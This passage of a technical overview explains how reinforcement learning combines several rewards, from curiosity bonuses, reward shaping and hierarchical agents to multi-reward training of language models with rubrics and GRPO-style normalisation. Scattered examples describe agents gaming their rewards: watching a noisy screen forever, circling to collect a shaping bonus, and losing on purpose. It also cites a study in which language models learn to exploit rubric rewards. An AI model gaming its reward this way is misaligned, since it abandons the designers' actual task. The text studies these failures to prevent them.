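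Networks can learn during training to use their memory to adjust how fast they learn. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues reported that a recurrent network with frozen weights learned faster when reward probabilities were changing than when they were stable, as people do, even though nobody had given it a rule for adjusting its learning rate.

Direct comparisons with explicit modulation are few and small. Vecoven and colleagues compared their modulated system with a standard recurrent network that had the same number of recurrent units and nearly the same number of parameters. Over 15 runs per task, the modulated system learned faster on average and reached better policies. On the simplest task, the recurrent network caught up when the main network had no hidden layers, but its results depended much more on the choice of architecture. The modulated system's second network is also recurrent,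 so the experiment compares two ways of using memory.

In a side experiment, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues ran a recurrent agent on their hardest robot-arm benchmark. The agent succeeded on 10 percent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, about the same as their modulated networks. They suggest that gating may also explain the success of recurrent agents, and argue that their own layer provides gating in a form that trains faster. Recurrent networks can evidently learn modulation for themselves, and building it in seems mainly to make learning more reliable.

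Both approaches depend on training across tasks that resemble those the agent will face later. A robot trained only with moved desks may not respond sensibly to a slippery floor. Lee and colleagues' formulas don't need this training, but they raise the learning rate only if the change makes the agent's learners disagree.

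## How do curiosity and hierarchical methods use several signals?

Making an agent act more randomly helps only if random actions sometimes earn a reward. Suppose the delivery robot is in an unfamiliar building where only one desk gives a reward, and reaching it takes 20 correct choices in a row, each among three directions. A robot that picks directions at random succeeds about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Until then every reward is zero, so if its values also start at zero, it has no prediction errors to learn from.

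Curiosity methods reward the agent for finding things out, and hierarchical methods reward it for reaching intermediate goals. Designers don't value either behavior for its own sake, so they have to make sure that the agent doesn't pursue these rewards instead of the task.

### Rewards for novelty, error and progress

An intrinsic reward is one that the agent generates for itself. The program usually adds it to the task reward with a weight w:

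total reward = task reward + w × intrinsic reward

The simplest curiosity method rewards novelty. The program counts the visits n to each state and gives a reward of 1/√n, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so a robot needs an approximate count that treats similar images as one state.

Other agents receive an intrinsic reward for surprise. The agent trains a network to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. One version outscored a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games, although the score was never part of its reward. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets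 harder to predict as the agent breaks more of them, so breaking bricks earns intrinsic reward. The researchers also built a nine-room maze that gave a reward only at the end. An agent trained only on that reward never found the goal, while agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time. An agent that seeks it prefers places where its predictions are improving over places where they are merely bad.

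### The noisy screen

The difference matters if the robot's corridor contains a screen showing random static. The robot can never learn to predict the static, so if it is rewarded for prediction error, it can collect the same reward forever by watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. When Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal reliably after long training.

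The same trap can occur without a screen. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a learning-progress reward instead:

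intrinsic reward = expected log error before the latest update − log error now

One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the first network's error used to be. If the error in a corridor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69. The error stays the same in front of the screen, so the reward there averages zero.

They tested this on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that replaced the car's observation with random numbers. Each agent's score is the share of 100 regions it visited.

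| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Prediction error on features the agent controls | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least exploration to noise, but without noise, four of the six alternatives in the test explored more than it did. Under noise, its lead over disagreement was also smaller than the variation between its own runs, and each method had five runs.

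Learning progress is also hard to measure. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network may still be learning while its error stays flat or temporarily rises, and proposes tracking changes in its parameters instead.

People are also drawn to the noisy screen. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 participants search a network of images for prizes of 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One branch led to 50 images that followed each other at random and never led to a prize. Participants who had found only the 2-franc prize kept returning to the random images, with no sign of losing interest over the remaining rounds. Some who had already found the top prize also went back. A model of novelty-seeking explained participants' choices better than models of surprise-seeking or information-seeking.

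### Separate values for task and novelty

Random Network Distillation (RND) computes an intrinsic reward without predicting the future. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use a target network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list, and its error is the intrinsic reward, which is high for observations unlike those it has trained on. The reward for watching a coin flip fades once the agent has seen both heads and tails, because the target network always produces the same list for the same picture.

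RND is still vulnerable to noise that keeps producing new images. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as a goal-directed agent did. In Hou and colleagues' valley, noise reduced RND's coverage by 38.5 percent.

The agent learns a separate value for each reward and adds them:

V = V(task) + V(novelty)

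This lets the two rewards follow different rules. In their main experiments, Burda and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.999 for task reward and 0.99 for novelty reward. Losing a game ends the stream of task reward, but the stream of novelty reward continues into the next game. If novelty reward ended too, the agent would be too cautious to try a risky jump towards a secret room. If task reward also continued, the agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat.

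| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Same learner, task reward only | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Same learner, prediction-error curiosity | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The 2018 score on Montezuma's Revenge was the first to beat the average human's without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Separate values alone don't explain the score, because a single value did slightly better than two when both rewards were counted only until the game ended and had the same discount factor. This fits the earlier result that splitting a reward doesn't by itself change what an agent does.

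Once the RND agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often started interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### Agent57

How much curiosity is useful depends on the game and on how far training has got. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained 32 policies at once, each with its own curiosity weight wⱼ and discount factor γⱼ. Policy j values an action as

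Qⱼ = Qⱼ(task) + wⱼQⱼ(novelty)

Separate networks estimate the two parts, but both estimate the value of the same combined policy. This avoids the false-control problem, in which each reward's learner estimates value as if it will choose the later actions. The most curious policies have the shortest horizons, and the least curious have the longest, with discount factors up to 0.9999.

A bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies at the start of each game. It favours policies that have recently scored well and occasionally tries others. It compares policies by game score alone, so curiosity affects what the agent experiences but not how the bandit ranks the policies. In several games, the bandit chose policies with a high curiosity weight and a short time horizon early in training, then moved to policies with a lower curiosity weight and a longer horizon.

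Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Its predecessor, which used its policies equally often, beat it on 51. Curiosity was only part of the reason, since a related agent without any curiosity reward beat the benchmark on 52 games, and on 54 once a bandit chose its discount factor. Agent57 also needed 78 billion frames to beat the benchmark on the last game, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a much more efficient successor. After 200 million frames, the successor scored 217,587 on Asteroids, against 105,058 for Agent57 after 90 billion, but it was still far behind on Alien (41,049 against 252,890).

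One small test shows how a curiosity reward can work against the task. An agent in an empty room of 15 × 15 squares gets 1 point for stepping on a coin, which ends the episode. With a large enough curiosity weight, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit all the other squares. The single network in Agent57's predecessor had trouble representing both this policy and the one that heads straight for the coin. Separate networks for the two rewards largely solved the problem.

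### Exploration rewards for language models

Language models can also stop exploring too early. When a model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, it writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker rewards the correct ones. The model often settles on a few familiar approaches.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus for solutions that the model itself considers unlikely:

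bonus = −(1/T) × sum of log P(token)

T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The program caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Bonus during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Weight falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
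| Weight falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Weight starts high, then drops abruptly | 50.6% |

A bonus that never fades did not improve performance on average. The best result probably slightly overstates how well the method works, because Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same benchmarks they used to report that result.

In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reward novelty only when the answer is correct. The bonus is larger for solutions that differ more from earlier ones to the same problem. In tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks, the bonus raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 4.0 percentage points and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 4.2 points. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model earns a bonus for consulting a textbook only if its final solution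 is correct, and the weight on the bonus changes over training.

Counting visits is harder with text than with rooms. Dai and colleagues tried a simple counting method and found that most solutions fell into the same few categories, so the counts gave little information about novelty. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a different counting method and reports better results than strong baselines on mathematics and database queries.

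Exploration rewards don't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had found. On one class of problems, the trained agent solved four that the original model could not, but failed three that the original could solve. Training with the task reward alone produced a larger net gain. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus had little room to increase exploration. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) warns that an exploration reward can become a competing objective that distorts training.

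Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object to calling such bonuses curiosity in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. Dai and colleagues' bonus measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, whereas a curious agent in the older sense predicts how its environment will respond and acts to improve those predictions. An agent studying a new material, for example, would choose the experiment whose outcome best separates its competing hypotheses. The objection doesn't affect the benchmark results, but it means they are poor evidence about how an agent would investigate something unfamiliar.

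### Which bonuses leave the task alone?

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a class of bonuses that never change the best policy. The designer chooses any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, called its potential, and pays the agent

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Adding such a bonus is called potential-based shaping. A loop in the office shows why the form matters. Corridors connect junctions A, B and C in a triangle. The desk is one step from B and two from A or C. A delivery earns 10 points and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99.

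Suppose the designers give the robot 2 points whenever it gets closer to the desk. The robot can go from A to B and then to the desk, but it can also circle from A to B to C and back to A forever. Each lap earns it 2 points for the step from A to B, and it loses no points for moving away from the desk on the way back.

Now let Φ be −2 times the distance to the desk, so Φ is −4 at A and C, −2 at B and 0 at the desk. The step from A to B earns 0.99 × (−2) + 4 = 2.02, but the step from B to C earns 0.99 × (−4) + 2 = −1.96. These are the discounted totals from A:

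| Route | Parcel | Naive bonus | Total with naive bonus | Shaping bonus | Total with shaping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the desk | 9.9 | 4.0 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 13.9 |
| In circles for ever | 0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the naive bonus, the robot should never deliver the parcel. With the shaping bonus, both routes earn the same 4 points, so only the parcel matters. This happens on every route, because each potential appears twice with opposite signs:

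[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total bonus depends only on where the robot starts. The proof requires potentials to be bounded and the potential at the end of an episode to be zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. They cite Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's simulated bicycle, which learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for riding towards its goal but received no penalty for riding away.

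Shaping can still greatly speed up learning. The best choice of Φ is the true value of each state, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for common table-based learners, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at Φ. Φ therefore serves as a first guess that the agent can correct with experience.

The theorem can be used to distinguish a helper signal from an additional goal. A shaping bonus is always a helper signal. A count-based novelty bonus lacks the form the theorem requires, but it shrinks with every visit, so the task reward eventually outweighs it in places the agent has visited often enough. A prediction-error bonus near a noisy screen never shrinks, so watching the screen becomes an additional goal.

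A bonus for unusual methods can change which method earns the most reward, even if only correct answers receive it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a correct answer by an unusual method earns 1.2. A familiar method that works 90 percent of the time earns 0.90 on average, while an unusual one that works 80 percent of the time earns 0.96. To maximize its average reward, the model should use the less reliable method for as long as the bonus lasts.

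The drive-reduction reward from earlier looks like shaping, but has no γ:

D before − D after = (D before − γD after) − (1 − γ)D after

The part in brackets is a shaping bonus with Φ = −D, so it can't affect the best policy. The rest is a small penalty for the current drive, which gives the agent its goal of staying near its set-points.

A designer who uses a bonus without the shaping form has to decide when to phase it out. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns this timing by training across many simulated lifetimes, each with 100 choices among ten options with unknown payouts. An inner learner starts afresh in each lifetime, while a second network, which can't see the rewards within a lifetime, learns how to guide it. This network first spread its preference over all ten options and then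 settled on one. The combined agent earned 87.7 points, while an agent with a standard exploration bonus earned 72.9. However, the comparison puts the standard bonus at a disadvantage, because exploration had half the influence over every choice in both agents and that bonus can't switch itself off.

### Options and feudal agents

Curiosity works best for discoveries that are close by. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, any of four keys opens any of six doors, and each key works once. The last two doors block the final room, so the player has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for using them. Burda and colleagues found that RND gave their agent too little incentive to save keys, and the agent only rarely found the solution by chance.

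Hierarchical methods let the agent plan in larger steps. An option, as Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined it in 1999, consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. "Go to the lift" could be one. The agent chooses among options as it would among actions. If an option lasts k steps and collects rewards r₁ to rₖ, the prediction error is

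δ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(next state, any option) − Q(state, option)

If each option covers five of the 20 choices in the unfamiliar building, and the robot has three options at each stage, a random sequence succeeds once in 81 attempts. But the robot first has to learn useful options, and extra rewards can help it do that.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in 1993. A higher level, the manager, sets a goal, and a lower level, the worker, earns a reward for reaching it, even if the goal is useless for the task. If the manager sends the robot to the wrong floor, the worker still learns how to use the lift, while the manager earns nothing and learns to choose better goals. In 2017 Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues built a version with neural networks. Its manager sets a direction in a learned space, and the worker's extra reward depends on how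 closely its movement follows that direction.

The two levels can make learning harder for each other. While the worker is still learning, the same instruction leads to different results over time, so the manager's estimates keep going out of date.

Pape, Oddo and colleagues (2012), in *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration*, used curiosity to deal with a similar problem in a robot finger. The finger had several modules, each with its own reward:

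- An explorer module earned more for states it had rarely visited.
- Each skill module earned 1 for producing a particular kind of touch sensation and 0 otherwise.
- A module called the progressor earned a reward when the skills' long-term rewards changed, in either direction.

A skill could call other skills. When one skill changed, those that relied on it became inaccurate, but the change also led the progressor to practise the changed skill until it was stable. The finger developed a small set of movements without any outside task, and Pape and colleagues then had it use them to tell surfaces apart by texture. *HAC Explore* (2021) combines curiosity and hierarchy differently, by adding RND's novelty reward to a hierarchical agent so that it can explore over longer distances.

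### Scheduling several rewards

In Scheduled Auxiliary Control, which Martin Riedmiller and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2018, designers write a list of simple rewards. For a robot arm learning to stack blocks, these included rewards for touching a block, moving one and bringing two close together. The agent learns a separate policy for each of these rewards and another for the main task.

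A scheduler picks one policy, lets it run for a fixed time and then picks again. Suppose it picks touching, then moving, then stacking. The touching policy leaves the arm beside a block, which is a much better starting point for moving and stacking than a random position. One version of the scheduler picks at random, and another learns which sequences lead to reward on the main task.

Every policy learns from all the data, including data collected while another policy was in control. If the arm accidentally lifts a block while trying to touch it, the lifting policy learns from that too. The agent never adds the rewards together, so the reward for touching blocks can't compete with the reward for stacking them in the final policy. In simulation, the agent learned stacking and tidying tasks from rewards given only for success. The method also trained a real arm from scratch. The designers still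 had to know that touching and moving are useful steps towards stacking.

### Many predictions and subproblems

An agent can learn to predict some extra signals without trying to maximise them. In 2011 Sutton and colleagues introduced Horde, in which thousands of small learners make predictions in parallel from one robot's experience. Each learner has its own signal in place of a reward. For the delivery robot, one learner might predict how much charge the robot would use if it drove to the lift, and another how soon it would hit a wall if it kept going straight. The learners use the usual prediction error, but many of their signals are neither good nor bad for the robot. Successor features, discussed under changing needs, are predictions of this kind.

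Such predictions can also improve the network that chooses actions. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on extra tasks, such as changing parts of the image and predicting upcoming rewards. These tasks shared layers with the main policy, but the policy was not trained to maximize their rewards. In a set of 3D mazes, the agent learned about ten times as fast as the earlier algorithm it was based on.

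Horde and Scheduled Auxiliary Control leave open where the extra goals should come from. *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots* (Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2020) calls this a central open issue. It says an agent should generate its own goals and learn skills from them that are useful for tasks nobody has yet specified.

Sutton's recent answer is for the agent to set itself many subproblems that respect the original reward. The agent learns features that describe its situation, such as being at the lift. For each feature that seems important, it looks for an option that maximises

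task reward until stopping + V(final state) + κ × feature in the final state

with later terms discounted as usual. The bonus κ (kappa) makes the agent reach the feature, but task rewards on the way still count. Suppose that arriving at the lift is worth 10 in total, and γ is 0.9. A route through a crowd takes two steps and loses 5 points on the first, while a side route takes four steps and loses 1. A feudal worker that earns only the 10 points would go through the crowd, which scores 9.0 against 7.3. With the task reward included, the crowd scores 4.0 and the side route 6.3, so the robot takes the side route.

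Sutton, Marlos Machado and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in small grid worlds, options of this kind were more useful for planning than options that took the shortest path to a subgoal. In 2025 Sutton proposed an architecture built around them, called OaK (Options and Knowledge). The agent would keep creating features, learn an option for each promising one, learn to predict where each option leads, and plan with those predictions. It would then keep the features that proved useful for planning. Sutton, who also proposed the reward hypothesis, intends all these subproblems to serve a single reward. The full design requires networks that can keep learning indefinitely and invent good features, which are both unsolved problems.

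| Approach | Who sets the extra signals? | In parallel or in turn? | Are they meant to vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity bonus | Designers choose the formula, and the agent computes the reward | In parallel with the task reward | Usually |
| Feudal agent | The manager picks goals from a space the designers define | One goal at a time | No, the worker needs them to follow the manager |
| Scheduled Auxiliary Control | Designers | The agent acts on one at a time and learns from all of them | Yes, the main policy can run alone |
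| Reward-respecting subproblems | The agent, from its own features | The agent learns many in parallel and follows one option at a time | No, the agent keeps useful ones for planning |

A permanent signal does the least harm when it trains a skill but isn't part of the total the agent uses to choose among skills. Sutton's agent can keep its option for reaching the lift for years because it uses that option only when its planner predicts that doing so will earn more task reward. When the program adds a curiosity bonus to the task reward, the agent no longer chooses by task reward alone, so the bonus's weight has to decrease over time.

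## How are language models trained on several rewards?

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as an agent whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. The reward usually comes once, at the end of an answer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the training signal for each answer is called its advantage:

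advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says that deciding what to reward, and how much, is one of the central difficulties. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right, but developers may also care about its length, style and consistency.

### From one preference score to several

Early chat models learned from a single score. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to score the preferred answer higher, using the Bradley–Terry rule:

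P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If a reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. That single score has to reflect everything the raters care about. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other. They still trained a single reward model on both sets of comparisons.

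Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety therefore got a reward of 0.1.

Later that year, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University published Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximised average reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep average cost below a limit. After three rounds, harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen from 53 percent to about 2.5 percent. Because the limit applied to the average, a model could still meet it while giving a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones, as described earlier.

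Other developers replaced broad judgements with specific rules. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) used a separate model to estimate whether an answer broke any rule on a list. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) used a language model to check simple statements about each answer, such as whether it was judgmental, and added a weighted sum of the results to the helpfulness score. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that penalises both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

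In its 2025 work on "safe completions", which it used for GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. An equal-weight average would give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8, so the dangerous answer would score almost as well as the refusal.

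### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric extends rule-based scoring to questions without a single right answer. It lists criteria for a good answer, a language model judges the answer against each one, and the program combines the judgements into a reward. *RUBAS* (2026) describes recent rubrics for medical and scientific reasoning and checklists for following instructions, and applies rubrics to agent safety.

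*QUBRIC* (2026) uses some yes-or-no criteria that are specific to the question and others, such as safety, factuality and formatting, that apply to every question. The judge grades each criterion separately so that one judgement is less likely to influence another. *QUBRIC* divides the score by the total weight of the criteria, so a question with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than one with five.

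*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, adds rewards for format, citations and the use of search tools to the rubric score, and gives the rubric the largest weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights were these:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

A report that earns 0.6 on the rubric, 0.5 for citations and full marks for format and search gets 0.3 from the rubric, 0.1 from citations and 0.3 from format and search combined, for a total of 0.7. The rubric has the largest weight in this example, but the other three parts together count for just as much, so a report could meet none of the rubric's criteria and still earn 0.5.

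Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but they only approximate quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models can learn to exploit them.

### What developers combine

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubrics, general criteria and checks written as code, and notes that recent reports from model developers suggest they use similar mixtures. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives one of the fuller descriptions of such a mixture. For general conversation, the developers divide response quality into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. They treat correctness as a prerequisite, because a polished answer with a factual error can mislead the user.

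Z.ai also blends three kinds of scorer. Fixed rules are precise but can check only what a programmer can write down. Reward models that output a score directly are efficient and consistent, but easier to exploit. Language models that judge answers are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. *GLM-5* doesn't report how much weight each scorer gets.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek no longer trains conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

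*SafeWork-R1* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, publishes its formula for training a model that handles both text and images:

reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task

The first part of the reward is for attention to the important areas of an image. The helpfulness part also covers caution when a request is risky. The format part requires the model to reason before it answers, and the task part covers safety, values, factual accuracy and instruction-following. Three trained models, called verifiers, judge safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge verifier learned to reject correct answers that the model gave with low confidence, so that training doesn't reward lucky guesses.

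The laboratory set the four weights to comparable scales so that no part of the reward would dominate. Comparable weights can't ensure this by themselves, because a part's influence also depends on how much it varies between answers. For example, if every answer in a group has the right format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

In a later stage, the model learns to search for information and state its confidence. Training maximises accuracy while a Lagrange multiplier keeps a measure of reliability at or above 0.9. The laboratory found that balancing the two by hand typically failed to keep training stable.

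### How normalisation loses information

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a problem when the reward is a sum. Suppose the model writes two answers to a prompt, and two rewards, each either 0 or 1, score them. If the worse answer earns neither reward and the better answer earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so the model learns no more when the better answer earns both rewards than when it earns one.

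*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately and then adding the results. A reward on which the answers tie contributes nothing, so the better answer gets an advantage of about 0.71 if it wins on one reward and about 1.41 if it wins on both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

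*BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that if the program adds the rewards before normalising them, two answers with the same weighted total always get the same advantage, however different their individual scores are. Normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages, but doesn't always. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward scores three answers 1, 1, 0 and the other scores them 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, not the non-zero advantages Liu and colleagues report, because the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly.

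The first test of GDPO trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent with GRPO. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation would also distinguish earning one reward from earning both, but models trained that way never learned the format.

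The correctness reward in this test ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. GDPO puts both on the same scale, so some of its advantage may come from giving format more weight, which a developer could also do by changing the reward weights in GRPO. The mathematics tests are fairer in this respect because the rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens were both either 0 or 1. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in 4, and it exceeded the length limit less often in all 15.

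*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), by a separate team, applied GDPO to an image generator. Training on faithfulness to the prompt alone, or on a learned measure of human preference alone, made the other worse. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5 percent and the preference score by 3.5 percent.

Normalisation can also make a trivial difference look important. If two answers both fail the task and earn bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, as if one had succeeded. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents whose training collapsed under a small bonus. The bonus was a change in potential, like the shaping bonuses in the previous section, so its total was bounded. But the program normalised each step against a pool of up to 200 steps, and some advantages reached 5 to 9. With four attempts in the pool, no advantage could have reached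 2. GDPO doesn't solve this, because it scales up every reward that varies at all.

### Keeping the main reward in charge

Developers often want correctness to matter more than brevity. They can lower the weight on brevity, but the reduction may have to be large. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers barely changed. Staying short is much easier than solving hard problems, so the model still learned it first. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

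They also tried rewarding brevity only in correct answers. With that change, lowering the weight on brevity had the steady effect they expected.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that this approach, which several recent papers use, discards information about wrong answers. They propose PAPO, which also normalises the two rewards separately. If the two advantages have the same sign, PAPO adds them. If they conflict, it shrinks the main one towards zero but never past it:

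combined = main × [1 − tanh(α × |secondary| / |main|)]

Here α sets the strength of the secondary reward. The methods give different results for a group of four answers with equal weights (α = 1), leaving out GDPO's final rescaling:

| Answer | GRPO on the total | GDPO | Brevity counts only if correct | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Correct, long | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
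| Wrong, long | −1.50 | −1.37 | −0.87 | −1.45 |
| Wrong, short | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.87 | 0.11 |

GDPO scores the short wrong answer above the correct ones, because only one answer is short and normalisation magnifies rare successes. PAPO ranks the correct answers above the wrong ones and still distinguishes between the two wrong ones. But its last step subtracts the group average, which turns the short wrong answer's advantage from slightly negative to slightly positive, so the model would still become slightly more likely to give that answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and guarantee only that answers the main reward favours stay above those it disfavours.

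A reward formula meant to enforce priorities can reverse them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose research ideas, which a judge scores on five primary criteria, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic, which means that primary criteria should come first. As printed, however, the reward is the number of primary criteria met if that number is at least 4, and otherwise the number of all criteria met. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore gets a reward of 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria gets 5.

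| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Printed reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

An idea that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones loses 3 points if it improves on a fourth primary criterion. A perfect idea scores lower than one with two serious flaws. The formula in the last column enforces the ranking because one primary criterion carries more weight than all four secondary ones combined.

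After a round of feedback, the trained model still outperformed the model it started from on all five primary criteria. The flaw may have mattered little at first, because its first drafts met only about 1.5 primary criteria on average. After feedback, its drafts met about 3.2, close to the point where further improvement reduces the reward. It would have been simple to catch the error by listing every combination of scores and checking that meeting another criterion never lowers the reward.

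### Learning from judges who disagree

All these methods need someone to define each reward. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from several teachers who want different things. Each teacher compares pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour, and *LEMUR* trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers. It then trains a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, and the people affected choose among them.

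They tested this on simulated landing, hopping, running and drawer-closing tasks, not on language models. *LEMUR* came closer than the baselines to an agent that knew the true rewards. However, the program is given each teacher's weighting of the underlying goals, and teachers must make comparisons under slightly different weightings, which people may find hard to do consistently.

A single teacher may also be unable to choose between two options. Standard preference training forces a choice or discards the comparison. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher answer that one option is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better on something important. This drops the completeness axiom discussed earlier and treats indecision as evidence that goals conflict.

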